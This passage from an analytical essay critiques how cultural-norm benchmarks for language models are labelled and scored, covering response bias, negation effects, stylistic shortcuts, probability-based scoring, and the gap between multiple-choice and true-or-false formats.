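Singh and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to represent the two decisions separately, though they say their data can't establish this. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the difference was 11 points for Qwen3.5-4B but 55 points for the larger Mistral-7B. For Google's small Gemma model, the difference shrank from 56 to 15 points when the model wrote a short explanation before answering, so some of the confusion seems to come from answering immediately. But asking for explanations loses one advantage of a true-or-false test,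 which is that the answers are very short.

### Norms that people may sometimes break

Even a norm that applies may allow exceptions. *CultureForest* labels each norm's strictness "Yes", "Sometimes" or "No", based on three language models' judgements of whether it is ever acceptable to break the norm. The label is "Yes" if any model answered "Yes", "No" if all three answered "No", and "Sometimes" otherwise.

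The question "is it ever acceptable" is poorly worded, because "Yes" and "Sometimes" mean almost the same thing as answers to it. For example, both are right if people may use a fork in a Beijing steakhouse. But the designers discarded norms labelled "Yes" and kept those labelled "Sometimes", so a model's choice between two near-synonyms could decide whether a norm stayed in the benchmark. If "ever" includes emergencies, hardly any norm should be labelled "No", since even an Afghan with a broken right arm may have to offer food with the left hand.

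Behaviour that breaks only a "Sometimes" norm still gets the label "False", meaning culturally inappropriate. Only one of the three norms in a scene has to be strict, so up to two of its three "False" labels may depend on norms that people can sometimes break. Across the benchmark, that is up to 10,756 of the 16,134 "False" labels, but the designers don't publish the actual number.

Some of these labels will still be right, because a norm with exceptions may hold firmly in the scene described. Using a fork could be fine in a steakhouse but odd at a traditional banquet. Human reviewers judged only whether each behaviour followed or broke the norm as written, without relying on their own general knowledge, so they did not separate the right labels from the wrong ones. They found that 97.7% of the behaviours followed or broke the norm as intended, but this does not show that local people would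 mind the violations.

One published scene uses a norm that holds only for some people: "Some married Filipino women may hyphenate their maiden surname with their husband's surname". The plan requires one of the wrong behaviours to break this norm, but a woman who doesn't hyphenate her name doesn't break it, because the norm describes an option that some women choose.

*CultureForest* allows for exceptions when models write their own advice, counting "Sometimes" norms half as much as strict ones. The true-or-false part has no such adjustment. A model gets credit for a scene only if all four of its answers match the labels, so it loses that credit if it reasonably accepts one permissible exception.

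### A third label, two questions or fewer items?

A third label works best if the prompt states the rule and defines every answer. Most true-or-false tests of cultural knowledge can't state the rule, because they test whether the model has learned it. Without a stated rule, "does not apply" has no clear meaning, as in the story about Maria.

Asking one question about a norm's relevance and another about the behaviour lets a designer see which of the two a model misjudged. *Cultural Compass* uses a similar two-step method for chatbot replies. One language model picks the norms that are relevant to a user's message, and a second checks whether the reply violates them. For each norm, the researchers generate 40 messages, including eight unrelated ones that can show whether a chatbot brings up the norm where it doesn't belong. But the method depends on the two models' judgements, which human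 experts have not yet checked.

Splitting a question can also change the answers. Liang and colleagues had models classify norms as either universal or specific to a culture, and GPT-4.1 misclassified 70% of the universal norms as specific. When asked about the same norms one country at a time, no model linked more than 2% of the universal norms to any of the countries offered. A designer therefore can't assume that two narrow questions will together give the same result as the original one.

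The simplest solution is to drop the difficult items. Without its Neutral stories, NormAd-ETI would be a nearly balanced true-or-false test, with 943 acceptable and 875 unacceptable behaviours. However, it could no longer detect when a model applies norms too widely, for example by telling visitors to bring red envelopes in July. Dropping every "Sometimes" norm would do more damage, because the remaining strict rules would largely be taboos, such as the Muslim ban on pork, and norms like eating with chopsticks in China would be left out.

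Designers can keep many of these norms by writing statements about how strictly they hold. "Chinese people usually eat with chopsticks" is true, and "In China, it is never acceptable to eat with a fork" is false. A model that knows how strict the custom is can judge both correctly, without a third label. If a custom holds only for some people, designers can name them in the statement, provided someone knows who they are. Customs that nobody can confirm have to be left out.

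## Can a model score well without knowing the norms?

A model can score well up to a point without knowing the norms, by favouring one answer, reacting to a word such as "not", or picking up on the style in which designers write false statements. How much these habits help depends on how designers write the statements and calculate the score.

### Saying "true" too often

The CultureAtlas results from 2024 are a good example. The models are long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any test scored the same way. The last column gives Youden's J, calculated from the scores that Fung and colleagues published, assuming that the test has equal numbers of true and false statements.

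| Model | Precision | Recall | F-score | J, if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 84.2% | 42.1% | 56.1% | 0.34 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 63.6% | 77.1% | 69.7% | 0.33 |
| Llama-2 7B chat-HF | 75.1% | 28.2% | 41.0% | 0.19 |
| Llama-2 13B chat-HF | 89.9% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 0.18 |
| Vicuna 7B | 79.6% | 56.8% | 66.3% | 0.42 |
| Vicuna 13B | 67.4% | 81.2% | 73.7% | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT | 95.8% | 90.6% | 93.1% | 0.87 |

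On a balanced test, a model that always answered "true" would have an F-score of 66.7%. That is higher than the scores of four of the seven models, including Vicuna 7B, which clearly had some ability to distinguish true statements from false ones.

Fung and colleagues say that larger models generally do better. The F-score rises with size in two of the three pairs, but J barely changes in any of them. The smaller Llama-2 chat model labelled 42% of the true statements and 8% of the false ones as true, while the larger one labelled 77% and 44% as true. The increase was about as large for false statements as for true ones. ChatGPT's lead, however, is large on both measures.

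All of this depends on the unpublished balance of the test. Other ratios would change the picture:

| Test set | F-score of always "true" | J, Llama-2 7B chat | J, Llama-2 13B chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many true as false | 80.0% | 0.26 | −0.11 |
| Equal numbers | 66.7% | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Twice as many false as true | 50.0% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the larger model does worse than guessing. That is hard to believe, so true statements probably didn't dominate the test. But the results don't rule out the bottom row, where the larger model really is better.

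A model's tendency to answer "true" can also change from one country to another. The larger Llama-2 chat model accepted 80.9% of the true statements about countries such as the United States and Japan, but only 20.5% of those about countries such as Laos and Bhutan. Its F-score fell from 66.3% to 29.6%, mostly because it switched from usually saying "true" to usually saying "false". If each group had equal numbers of true and false statements, it also accepted 63% of the false ones in the first group and only 18% in the second. Its J was therefore poor in both, at 0.18 and 0.03.

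Fung and colleagues take the "HF" in the "chat-HF" rows to mean training on human feedback, and conclude that such training doesn't necessarily help. But in the names of Meta's released models, "hf" means a file format for software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models online. If the researchers used those releases, "chat" and "chat-HF" are the same model run twice. The 13B model would then have accepted 77.1% of the true statements in one run and 20.0% in the other, presumably because of a difference in the prompt or in how the researchers read its answers.

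A tendency to answer "false" could also explain why Llama-2 7B did worse on detailed statements. Its F-score on statements about people of a particular marital status was 13.7%. If its precision was above 50%, it accepted only 7% or 8% of the true statements. An F-score can't show whether the model knew little about these customs or rejected almost any statement with that much detail.

### The same answer to both statements

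In Macaron, the benchmark by Elsetohy and colleagues, each question yields one true and one false statement, so the balance of labels is known. The 21 models tested judged 65.8% of the statements correctly on average, but got both statements right in only 36.6% of the pairs. For the open-weight models, which anyone can download, the figures were 56.6% and 18.2%.

A little algebra shows how those open-weight models answered. Let *R* be the share of pairs with both answers right, *W* the share with both wrong, and *S* the share with one of each. The three add up to 1. A pair with one right answer counts half towards average accuracy *A*, so:

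A = R + S/2

Replacing *S* with 1 − *R* − *W* and rearranging gives:

R = 2A − 1 + W

Paired accuracy is therefore twice the average accuracy, minus one, plus the share of pairs with both answers wrong (*W*). For the open-weight models, 18.2% = 13.2% + *W*, so *W* is 5.0%. In the remaining 76.8% of pairs, one answer is right and the other wrong. Since one statement in each pair is true and the other false, this happens only when a model gives the same answer to both.

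| Group | Average accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Same answer to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models | 78.4% | 62.1% | 5.3% | 32.6% |
| Standard closed models | 71.7% | 48.4% | 5.0% | 46.6% |
| Open-weight models | 56.6% | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% |
| Tossing a coin | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

(The two DeepSeek runs count towards the top two groups, although DeepSeek's weights are public.)

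The open-weight models' paired accuracy of 18.2% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, mainly because they usually gave both statements in a pair the same answer. When they gave different answers, both were correct 78% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they did have some knowledge of the norms.

Elsetohy and colleagues attribute the gap between average and paired accuracy to "shallow response tendencies". A strong lean towards answering "true" or "false" would produce such a gap, but the figures don't show which way the models leaned. A model that accepted 94% of the true statements and 81% of the false ones could have exactly the open-weight scores, and so could one that accepted 19% of the true statements and 6% of the false ones.

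A model may also give the same answer to both statements in a pair because it doesn't know the norm, even if it has no general preference for "true" or "false". The two statements share almost all their words, and a model that doesn't know who gives red envelopes may reasonably rate "married couples" and "grandparents" as about equally plausible. The model should get no credit for the pair, whether the cause is ignorance or a general preference for one answer.

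Macaron's paired scores combine questions about norms, such as taboos, funerals and gifts, with questions about other matters, such as which country a surname comes from, the name of a president's first child, and how to convert a date between calendars. A model's paired accuracy on norms alone could therefore be higher or lower.

### Which way do models lean?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, a habit called acquiescence. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether five models do the same. The questions had two possible answers and concerned legal texts, for instance whether a clause in a contract is valid or void. Each model answered every question in several wordings:

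- **Neutral:** What kind of clause is this, "Valid" or "Void"?
- **Yes or no:** Is this clause valid?
- **Agreement:** Do you agree that this clause is valid?
- **Negated agreement:** Don't you agree that this clause is valid?
- **Disagreement:** Do you disagree that this clause is valid?

In English, all five models leaned the opposite way from people. Replacing the neutral wording with "Is this clause valid?" raised the share of answers against the first option from 14% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 37% to 63% for GPT-4o. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. In German, the share rose from 41% to 95% for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 83% to 63% for GPT-4o.

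Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The evidence is weaker than it looks for the disagreement wording, where "no" means that the clause *is* valid. Braun finds that four of the five models said "no" under this wording more often than they had chosen "void" under the neutral wording, but the matching neutral answer is "valid". All five models said "no" less often than they had chosen "valid". Llama-3.3-70B, for example, had chosen "valid" 1,768 times out of 3,394 but said "no" only 269 times.

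The English counts are more simply described as a tendency to reject the claim in the question, however it was worded. Bias against the claim may not explain all of the shift. The neutral wording always listed the same option first, so a preference for the first option could have inflated the baseline. For several models, changing to a yes-or-no question also increased correct rejections more than wrong ones, which would be unexpected if they were just saying "no" at random.

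Cultural tests can show the reverse of the result for legal clauses. In the audit of NormAd by Singh and colleagues, when the rule was removed and only a country name was left, recall fell from 92% to 66% for unacceptable behaviours, but only from 92% to 86% for acceptable ones. So the models favoured neither answer overall when they could read the rule, but leaned towards "acceptable" when they had to rely on memory. With only a country name, GPT-5.6 Luna recognised 97% of acceptable behaviours and 62% of unacceptable ones.

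Not every model leaned that way, and the answer format could change the lean. Ministral-3B accepted 52% of the acceptable behaviours when the prompt offered "Yes", "No" and "Neither", but 10% when it offered only "Yes" and "No". A designer who tested the model in just one format could easily mistake the format's effect for the model's own strictness.

### Statements with "not" in them

Many norms are prohibitions, so true statements about them often contain a negation. For example, "One must not stick chopsticks upright in rice" is true of Chinese table manners, but a model that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood will label it false.

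García-Ferrero, Altuna and colleagues (2023), in *This is not a Dataset*, found this habit in some models. They generated 381,300 sentences from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. For example, a program turned the fact that birds have bills into four kinds of sentence, about either birds or something that has no bill, and with or without "never". The table shows how often two models from 2023 were right about each kind. LLaMA-65B was trained only to continue text, while Vicuna-13B was also trained as a chatbot.

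| Example | Gold label | LLaMA-65B | Vicuna-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills are commonly part of birds. | True | 96.3% | 83.1% |
| Bills are never part of birds. | False | 3.1% | 85.1% |
| Bills are commonly part of human bodies. | False | 1.3% | 78.0% |
| Bills are never part of human bodies. | True | 99.3% | 2.6% |

LLaMA-65B answered "true" to almost every statement. The last row shows that Vicuna-13B answered "false" whenever a statement contained a negative. It still did well on the first three kinds, so a test with only those would have suggested that it understood negation.

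More training on such sentences raised Vicuna's accuracy to 95.7%, but it didn't teach the model a general rule. When García-Ferrero and colleagues trained Vicuna only on sentences without negation, it got about 96% of those right and about 6% of the negated ones, so it must have been ignoring words such as "never". Training on one sentence pattern also didn't carry over to all the others.

A test of norms can reward the same habit. If designers make false statements by adding "not" to true ones, a model can reject all of them without knowing any customs. The habit can also make a model reject true statements. In CultureAtlas, a version of Vicuna-13B rejected the true statement that Shanghainese pronouns "do not distinguish gender or case". One example can't show that the "not" caused the error, but designers could check by counting how often negatives occur under each label. Better still,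 they could write all four kinds of statement for each norm, as in the table.

Braun tested newer models, from 2024 and early 2025, but put the negation in the question rather than the statement. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,391 times when asked whether a clause was valid and 1,390 times when asked whether it *disagreed* that the clause was valid. The totals suggest that the reversal had little effect on its answers. GPT-4o was nearly consistent, answering "no" 1,977 times to the agreement wording and "yes" 1,918 times to the disagreement wording. The strongest models of 2026 may have no trouble with a simple "not", but a test that includes many small models still has to allow for errors with negation.

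### Style and familiar text

Style can reveal that a statement is false even when it contains no "not". The ornate description of the invented Bhutanese robes is not the only example in CultureAtlas. Fung and colleagues print nine true and nine false statements in all. The false ones are longer, averaging 26 words to the true ones' 21, because they often end with an explanation, such as that a flag shows "respect and loyalty to the nation".

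A program that marked every statement of more than 22 words as false and all others as true, regardless of content, would classify 13 of the 18 correctly, with a J of 0.44. That is slightly better than either Vicuna model did on the real test. The comparison favours the program, because 18 statements are very few and the cut-off was chosen to suit them. The rule might do much worse on the full test set. A designer could check this in a few minutes, and should do so before crediting a model with knowledge of Bhutan's norms.

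A different problem with true statements is that a model may recognise them from its training. Fung and colleagues rewrote many of their Wikipedia sentences, but much of the original wording remains.

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how well a model could score from familiarity alone, using 48,680 true and false statements about general facts in eight languages. One of its scores is the probability the model assigns to a statement's text, without asking it whether the statement is true. In English, a true statement scored higher than a false one 72.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Asking the model directly and comparing its probabilities for "True" and "False" did only slightly better, at 74.4%. In Hindi, the probability of the text did little better than chance, at 55.0%.

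This doesn't show that the model had memorised the statements. A model that has learned that Paris is in France will also give the word "France" a high probability after "Paris is in", so knowledge and familiarity are hard to distinguish. Familiarity might even favour the wrong answer for invented customs, since language models tend to give high probabilities to text that other language models wrote.

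Designers can reduce the problem by having one model rewrite both the true and the false statements, so that neither kind keeps its original style or wording. They can also collect customs from people, as Chiu and colleagues did, although a custom that someone describes from memory may still appear on many websites. García-Ferrero and colleagues had an unusual advantage because many of their sentences are so odd that nobody is likely to have written them before.

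### Two ways to check for shortcuts

One check is to hide the name of the culture. "In Barbados, people drive on the left" becomes "In a certain country, people drive on the left", which nobody can label true or false. If a model's answers still match the gold labels well above chance, it must be getting them from something other than knowledge of the cultures.

The designer has to hide more than the country's name, though. A statement about red envelopes at Chinese New Year still points to China, and the word "kira" still points to Bhutan. Removing every clue can leave very little of the sentence. A high score with the name hidden also doesn't always mean the test is flawed, because some false statements would be false of any country.

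Liang and colleagues hid the country in one part of their benchmark so that models would have to decide from the text alone whether a norm is universal or specific to a culture. Six Llama and Mistral models were right at least 97% of the time, but the two kinds of norm come from different kinds of source. Two-thirds of the universal norms come from benchmarks on safety and ethics, and another 18% from human-rights documents. The culture-specific ones come from surveys of residents and collections of customs. "No one shall be subjected to torture" sounds like a legal text, so a model could classify it by its tone.

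The Llama models almost never misclassified a universal norm, yet they accepted 71% to 74% of the statements that presented one as a local custom. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between knowing a norm's scope and acting on it. But a model that relied on the tone of the original text would produce the same results, because the new statements lack that tone.

The separate questions about each country support the same conclusion. Llama 4 Maverick linked 33% of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country, whereas no model did so for more than 2% of the universal norms. The models seem to have said "yes" too readily to anything that sounded like a custom, since a general tendency to say "yes" would have affected both kinds of norm. Some of the "wrong" countries will really share the norm, though. Style can't fully explain the results, because GPT-4.1 classified only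 77.1% of the norms correctly from the same texts.

The other check is to train a simple classifier to predict the gold labels from style alone. The designer removes the names, foods and customs from the statements, leaving features such as sentence length, punctuation and common words like "the" and "while". The classifier learns from one part of the test and predicts the labels of the rest. If half the statements are true and style is unrelated to the labels, it should score about 50%. If it scores 65%, style helps predict the labels, and a language model's 70% accuracy is very weak evidence that it knows the norms.

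Fung and colleagues report neither check, though their benchmark probably needs them most. Other designers have done things that cover part of the ground:

- Chiu and colleagues' trick of picking the option closest to the country's name shows how far a loose association can go in multiple choice.
- Singh and colleagues searched the NormAd stories for phrases that reveal whether the behaviour is acceptable. They flagged 10 of the 219 stories that NormAd's creators had rewritten for the corrected release, compared with one of the same 219 before. Removing the ten hardly changed the results.
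- *NormViz* pairs two images that show the same norm but have different labels, and keeps a pair only if local people confirm both points.

*NormViz* describes this filtering as a guard against biases from the image generator. The filtering does remove images with the wrong content, but people judging whether a scene is appropriate may miss patterns that a classifier would detect, such as a tendency for the inappropriate scenes to be darker.

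Even matched statements, like those in Macaron, can differ slightly in style. The correct answers could be longer or more precise than the wrong ones if annotators took more care over them, so the classifier would still be worth running.

### Does it matter how the answer is read?

Researchers can read a model's answer in two ways. They can let it write text and look for the word "true" or "false", or they can look at the probabilities that it gives to the two words and take the higher one. García-Ferrero and colleagues used the probabilities, counting an answer as "true" if this figure was above 0.5:

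P(True) / (P(True) + P(False))

Every statement then gets an answer. With generated text, a model can lose marks because it writes an explanation or ignores the required format.

Elsetohy and colleagues mainly used probabilities for the open-weight models and generated text for the rest. To check that this was fair, they tested six small models both ways. These are the results for English true-or-false statements:

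| Model | From probabilities | From generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.3% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.9% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.7% | 58.3% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Aya 23 8B | 50.4% | 50.0% |

They describe the differences as small and unsystematic. Neither method gives higher scores overall, since the gains and losses almost cancel out, but the differences aren't small for models this close to chance. Qwen2.5's J is 0.05 by probabilities and 0.17 with the other method, which moves it from fourth place to first, while Llama 3.1 drops from first to fourth.

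Llama 3.1's drop may be partly due to chance, because all four of its scores from generated text, including the multiple-choice and local-language scores, match what one would get from a sample of 80 questions rather than the full 1,977.

Probabilities can also separate knowledge from response bias. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.8 for the statement that married couples hand out red envelopes and 0.6 for the statement that schoolchildren do. Its answer to both is "true", so it fails the pair. Yet it ranked the two correctly, and a cut-off of 0.7 would have given the right answers. If a designer counts how often the true statement gets the higher probability, a general lean towards "true" won't affect the result.

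It matters which probabilities the designer uses. Srey and colleagues compared three options on their general facts. The table shows how often a true statement scored higher than a false one:

| Score | English | Hindi | Average of eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" alone | 61.8% | 54.3% | 59.1% |
| "True" compared with "False" | 74.4% | 64.0% | 69.4% |
| The statement's own probability, after a prompt describing it as factual or as non-factual | 77.8% | 58.1% | 68.9% |

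The probability of "True" alone does badly, probably because a model may also give some probability to other opening words, such as "Yes" or "This". Comparing it with the probability of "False" removes most of that effect. The last method measures how much more probable the statement itself becomes when the prompt describes it as factual, so the model never has to judge it true or false. This method worked best in English but not in Hindi, and the ranking of methods may not be the same for customs as for general facts.

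None of this helps much with the strongest models. Their developers often don't release the probabilities, and a reasoning model has usually reached an answer before it writes the final word, so the probability of that word is close to 1 even if the answer was uncertain. For these models, designers can at least publish separate acceptance rates for true and false statements, which are enough to calculate J and to show whether the model tends to answer "true" or "false".

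## How do the results compare with other tests of the same norms?

Models nearly always score higher when they pick a custom from a list than when they judge the options one at a time. Chiu and colleagues gave 29 models, mostly from 2024, the same 1,696 questions in both formats. OpenAI's o1, which came first in both, picked the right option for 89.6% of the questions but judged all four options correctly for only 61.4%.

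| Model | Multiple choice | True or false, all four right | Accuracy per statement, if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 89.6% | 61.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 88.8% | 60.5% | 88.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 84.3% | 38.9% | 79.0% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 73.9% | 21.2% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 66.9% | 47.3% | 82.9% |

(Chiu and colleagues give 28.7% as the lowest true-or-false score, but their full results have Mixtral-8x7B at 21.2%.)

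The multiple-choice and true-or-false formats put the models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. But some models rank very differently in the two formats. DeepSeek-V3 drops from 7th in multiple choice to 22nd in true-or-false, while Claude 3 Sonnet rises from 27th to 14th, so which of the two ranks higher depends on the test.

Chiu and colleagues suspect that models guess the most likely option in multiple-choice questions. They scored 40.4% by picking the option most closely associated with the country's name, which shows that some guessing can succeed, but not that o1 reached 89.6% that way.

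### How much of the drop comes from the scoring?

All-four scoring makes the drop look much bigger than the change in the model's judgements, because a single mistake costs the whole question. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right with probability *p*⁴. For o1:

p = 0.614^(1/4) = 0.885

The accuracy of 88.5% per statement isn't directly comparable with the 89.6% in multiple choice, because the two formats have different baselines. On a question with four options, one of them correct, a model that always answered "false" would get 75% of the statements right, whereas random guessing in multiple choice would average 25%.

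The comparison is fairer if a multiple-choice answer counts as four judgements, since picking one option amounts to calling it true and the other three false. A wrong pick is then two mistakes, accepting a false option and rejecting the true one. o1 picked wrongly on 10.4% of the questions, so about 5% of these implied judgements were wrong. In the true-or-false version, it made at least one mistake on 38.6% of the questions, so at least 9.7% of its judgements were wrong, or 11.5% if the mistakes were independent. Judging the options separately therefore roughly doubled o1's error rate per judgement, but its score fell by 28 points because a question counted as correct only if all four judgements were right.

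The error rate could rise partly because the true-or-false version requires a threshold for how plausible an option must be to count as true. In multiple choice, the model can compare the options, one of which must be the answer. A model that rates tissues as more likely than books for reserving a seat in Singapore will pick the right option in multiple choice, but it may still label both true when they are presented as true-or-false statements.

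Some of the "false" labels may also be wrong, because an option can be true without being the best answer. Suppose that each of the three "false" options has a 5% chance of being true. A model that knows every custom would still pick the best option every time, but its judgements would match all four labels on only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the questions. Chiu and colleagues' results don't show how many of a model's mismatches come from wrong labels and how many come from a lack of knowledge.

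Their baseline for guessing is also slightly too low. They give it as 6.25%, which is right for a model that tosses a coin for each statement. A model that guesses "true" only a quarter of the time does better on questions with one right answer:

0.25 × 0.75³ = 10.5%

That makes little difference to o1, but it matters for weak models with scores of around 10%.

### What does the human score of 92.4% measure?

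Chiu and colleagues compare both scores with a human accuracy of 92.4%, which makes people look slightly better than o1 in multiple choice and far better in true-or-false. But they describe only one task for people, the questionnaire whose votes also set the gold labels. This task matches neither format, because participants saw all four options together but could tick more than one.

All-four scoring could give people a much lower score. If all five annotators tick "chopsticks" and three also tick "spoon", which the benchmark then labels false, all five have found the right answer but only two match all four labels. People could score the same under both methods only if nobody who ticked the right options also ticked an extra one, which is unlikely because the questionnaire invited them to tick several.

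The researchers therefore probably used the same 92.4% for both formats. They could get a proper human baseline by showing new participants one option at a time. Until someone does that, the 31-point gap between people and o1 on the true-or-false version is not reliable.

### Questions with several right answers

The models did much worse on true-or-false questions with more than one right answer, averaging 20.9% on these 142 questions and 49.6% on the 1,554 with one right answer. For people, the difference was only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on a single answer.

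That explanation doesn't quite fit the format, because a model that receives only "spoon" can't be choosing between it and "chopsticks". The model may instead reject right answers that are less typical, or answer "false" too often. A model that rejected every wrong option and accepted half of the right ones would score 50% on questions with one right answer and 25% on questions with two. These scores are close to the averages, even though such a model would have no preference for a single answer.

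The results for o1 are harder to explain this way. Its two scores differ by 45.5 points, at about 65% and 20%. If it had rejected every wrong option and accepted 65% of the right ones, it would have scored about 42% on questions with two right answers. So o1 probably rejects right answers more often when they are less typical, although 142 questions are a small sample.

### Do gaps between regions depend on the format?

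Multiple choice can hide differences between regions, and all-four scoring can exaggerate them. The 29 models average 81.1% on the multiple-choice version for North America and 74.1% for the Middle East and West Asia, a gap of seven points. On the true-or-false version, they average 57.9% and 37.8%, a gap of 20 points.

Much of the increase comes from the scoring. If mistakes are independent, the true-or-false averages correspond to about 87% and 78% per statement, a gap of nine points. The models do seem to know less about the Middle East, but the all-four scores alone make the difference look much larger.

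Language has a smaller effect than question format. Three native speakers translated the questions about China, Taiwan and Hong Kong into Chinese, and Chiu and colleagues tested two models in both languages. GPT-4o fell from 62.4% in English to 57.0% in Chinese on true-or-false questions, and from 90.6% to 87.9% on multiple choice. Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese model, also did slightly worse in Chinese in both formats. There were only 149 questions, so each drop amounts to between four and nine questions.

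The benchmark by Elsetohy and colleagues lets researchers separate the effects of language and format. Each scenario has two multiple-choice questions and four true-or-false statements, half of them in English and half in a local language. Researchers can therefore change either the language or the format while keeping the other the same.

### Judging behaviour in a scene

The drop is even larger in *CultureForest*. In the easiest version, the model picks the best of four ways for a character to behave. In the next, it judges each behaviour separately, with all-four scoring. In the hardest, it sees no options and writes its own advice, which is scored from −100 if it breaks every norm to 100 if it follows all of them.

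| Model | Picks the best behaviour | Judges all four correctly | Score for its own advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 40.2% | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 53.3% | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 94.0% | 25.0% | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 31.4% | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.8% | 27.3% | 26.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.3% | 3.5% | 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 80.4% | 0.5% | 28.0 |

Scoring explains less of the drop for GPT-4.1 than for o1. GPT-4.1's multiple-choice answers imply that about 3% of its judgements were wrong, but when it judged the behaviours separately, at least 15% were wrong.

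One likely reason is that the characters' mistakes are subtle and usually well meant. A model that sees all four behaviours can pick the most careful one, such as the Afghan man greeting his cousin from a distance with his hand on his chest. It doesn't have to decide whether touching her shoulder would be wrong or just less polite.

The labels also affect the comparison. When a model judges each behaviour separately, it gets no credit for a scene if it reasonably accepts an exception to the norm. In multiple choice, accepting the exception doesn't lower its score, because the careful behaviour is still the best option.

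Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini get fewer scenes right than the 6.25% expected from coin tosses. *CultureForest* shows that badly formatted answers caused less than 3% of these two models' errors, and concludes that the models are limited in knowledge or reasoning. But a model that only lacked knowledge would score about as well as a guesser. Scores near zero suggest that these models gave nearly the same answer to everything. They can tell the behaviours apart to some extent, because they picked the best one more than 80% of the time. The researchers don't publish the acceptance rates for appropriate and inappropriate behaviour, which would show whether the models tended to accept or reject everything.

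Mistral-7B gets almost none of the scenes right in the true-or-false version, yet its written advice scores slightly higher than that of Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size. The models' advice seems to break norms only rarely. According to the automatic grader, GPT-5.2's advice followed 66.0% of the strict norms, broke 0.5% and did neither for the remaining 33.5%. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 55.6%, 1.0% and 43.4%. The grader makes too many mistakes for the difference between 0.5% and 1.0% to mean much.

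A model can give safe advice without being able to spot a mistake in someone else's description. If a user asks how to greet a cousin in Kabul, a polite and slightly vague answer will seldom offend anyone. To judge a description of the greeting, however, the model has to notice details such as a wink or the use of the wrong hand. A low true-or-false score is therefore a better guide to how the model would respond to a user who wants a plan checked for mistakes than to whether its own advice would be rude.

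### Does a norm belong to this country?

Liang and colleagues also tested the same norms in two formats. In one, the model answers separate yes-or-no questions about four countries. In the other, it picks one of six options: the four countries, "universal" and "none of the above".

Liang and colleagues report that the most common error changes with the format. In the yes-or-no questions, Llama 4 Maverick linked 33.0% of the culture-specific norms to at least one wrong country, an error they call "scope inflation". In the six-option version, the rate falls to 1.8%.

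But the term means saying "yes" to a wrong country in the yes-or-no questions, and choosing "universal" for a culture-specific norm in the six-option version. In the six-option version, Liang and colleagues count choosing a wrong country as "scope displacement", and Llama 4 Maverick made that error for 30.7% of the norms. So the confusion between countries hardly changed.

The table compares the same mistakes in both formats. The last two columns cover universal norms, such as the ban on torture. In the six-option format, any answer other than "universal" is an error. In the yes-or-no format, answering "yes" for at least one country is an error.

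| Model | Wrong country, six options | Wrong country, yes or no | Universal norm misjudged, six options | Universal norm misjudged, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.7% | 33.0% | 18.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.8% | 10.7% | 19.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.9% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.9% | 21.4% | 7.3% | 0.1% |

Fifteen of the 21 models gave wrong countries more often when choosing among six options than when answering separate yes-or-no questions. People did too. In a sample of the norms, they chose a wrong country for 12% when given six options and said "yes" to a wrong country for 8% when asked separate questions.

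The increase in errors about universal norms is real. Liang and colleagues attribute it to the country names, which they say draw models away from "universal". The wording may matter as much. With six options, the model has to identify the norm's "most likely cultural origin", which implies that the norm has one. In the yes-or-no version, the question is whether the norm is "specifically tied" to a country and not a general expectation elsewhere. Even a model that classifies human rights as a Western idea could answer "no" for France. A fair test of the format would use the same wording in both versions.

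A model with a low rate of wrong countries can also fail to recognise the right one. Claude Haiku 4.5 has the lowest rate in the yes-or-no version, at 3.0%, but it said "yes" to the norm's source country for only about 22% of the norms and to the neighbouring country for 2%, a difference of 20 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick, which has the highest rate of wrong countries, said "yes" to the source country for 66% and to the neighbour for 25%, a difference of 41 points. By this measure, it was about twice as good as Claude Haiku 4.5 at telling the right country from its neighbour.

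People answered 85% of the yes-or-no questions in their sample correctly. This is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering "no" would get 82% on the whole benchmark.

### Do models use the norms they know?

*CultureForest* tries to separate a model's knowledge of norms from its ability to apply them. It uses its pairs of statements and contradictions to check which norms a model recognises, before looking at how the model judges the scenes. GPT-5.2 recognised the smallest share of the norms among the top models tested this way, but it judged the most scenes correctly. *CultureForest* takes this as evidence that results depend on how well a model uses its knowledge as well as on how much it has.

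Differences in strictness could produce the same pattern. Half of the statements in the knowledge check and three-quarters of the behaviours in the scenes are false. If a model readily answers "false", its score will therefore fall more in the check than in the scenes. The table shows two invented models, each equally strict in both tests, that make their mistakes independently.

| | Lenient model | Strict model |
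|---|---|---|
| Accepts true items | 95% | 75% |
| Accepts false items | 25% | 10% |
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Norms counted as known | 71% | 68% |
| Scenes judged correctly | 40% | 55% |

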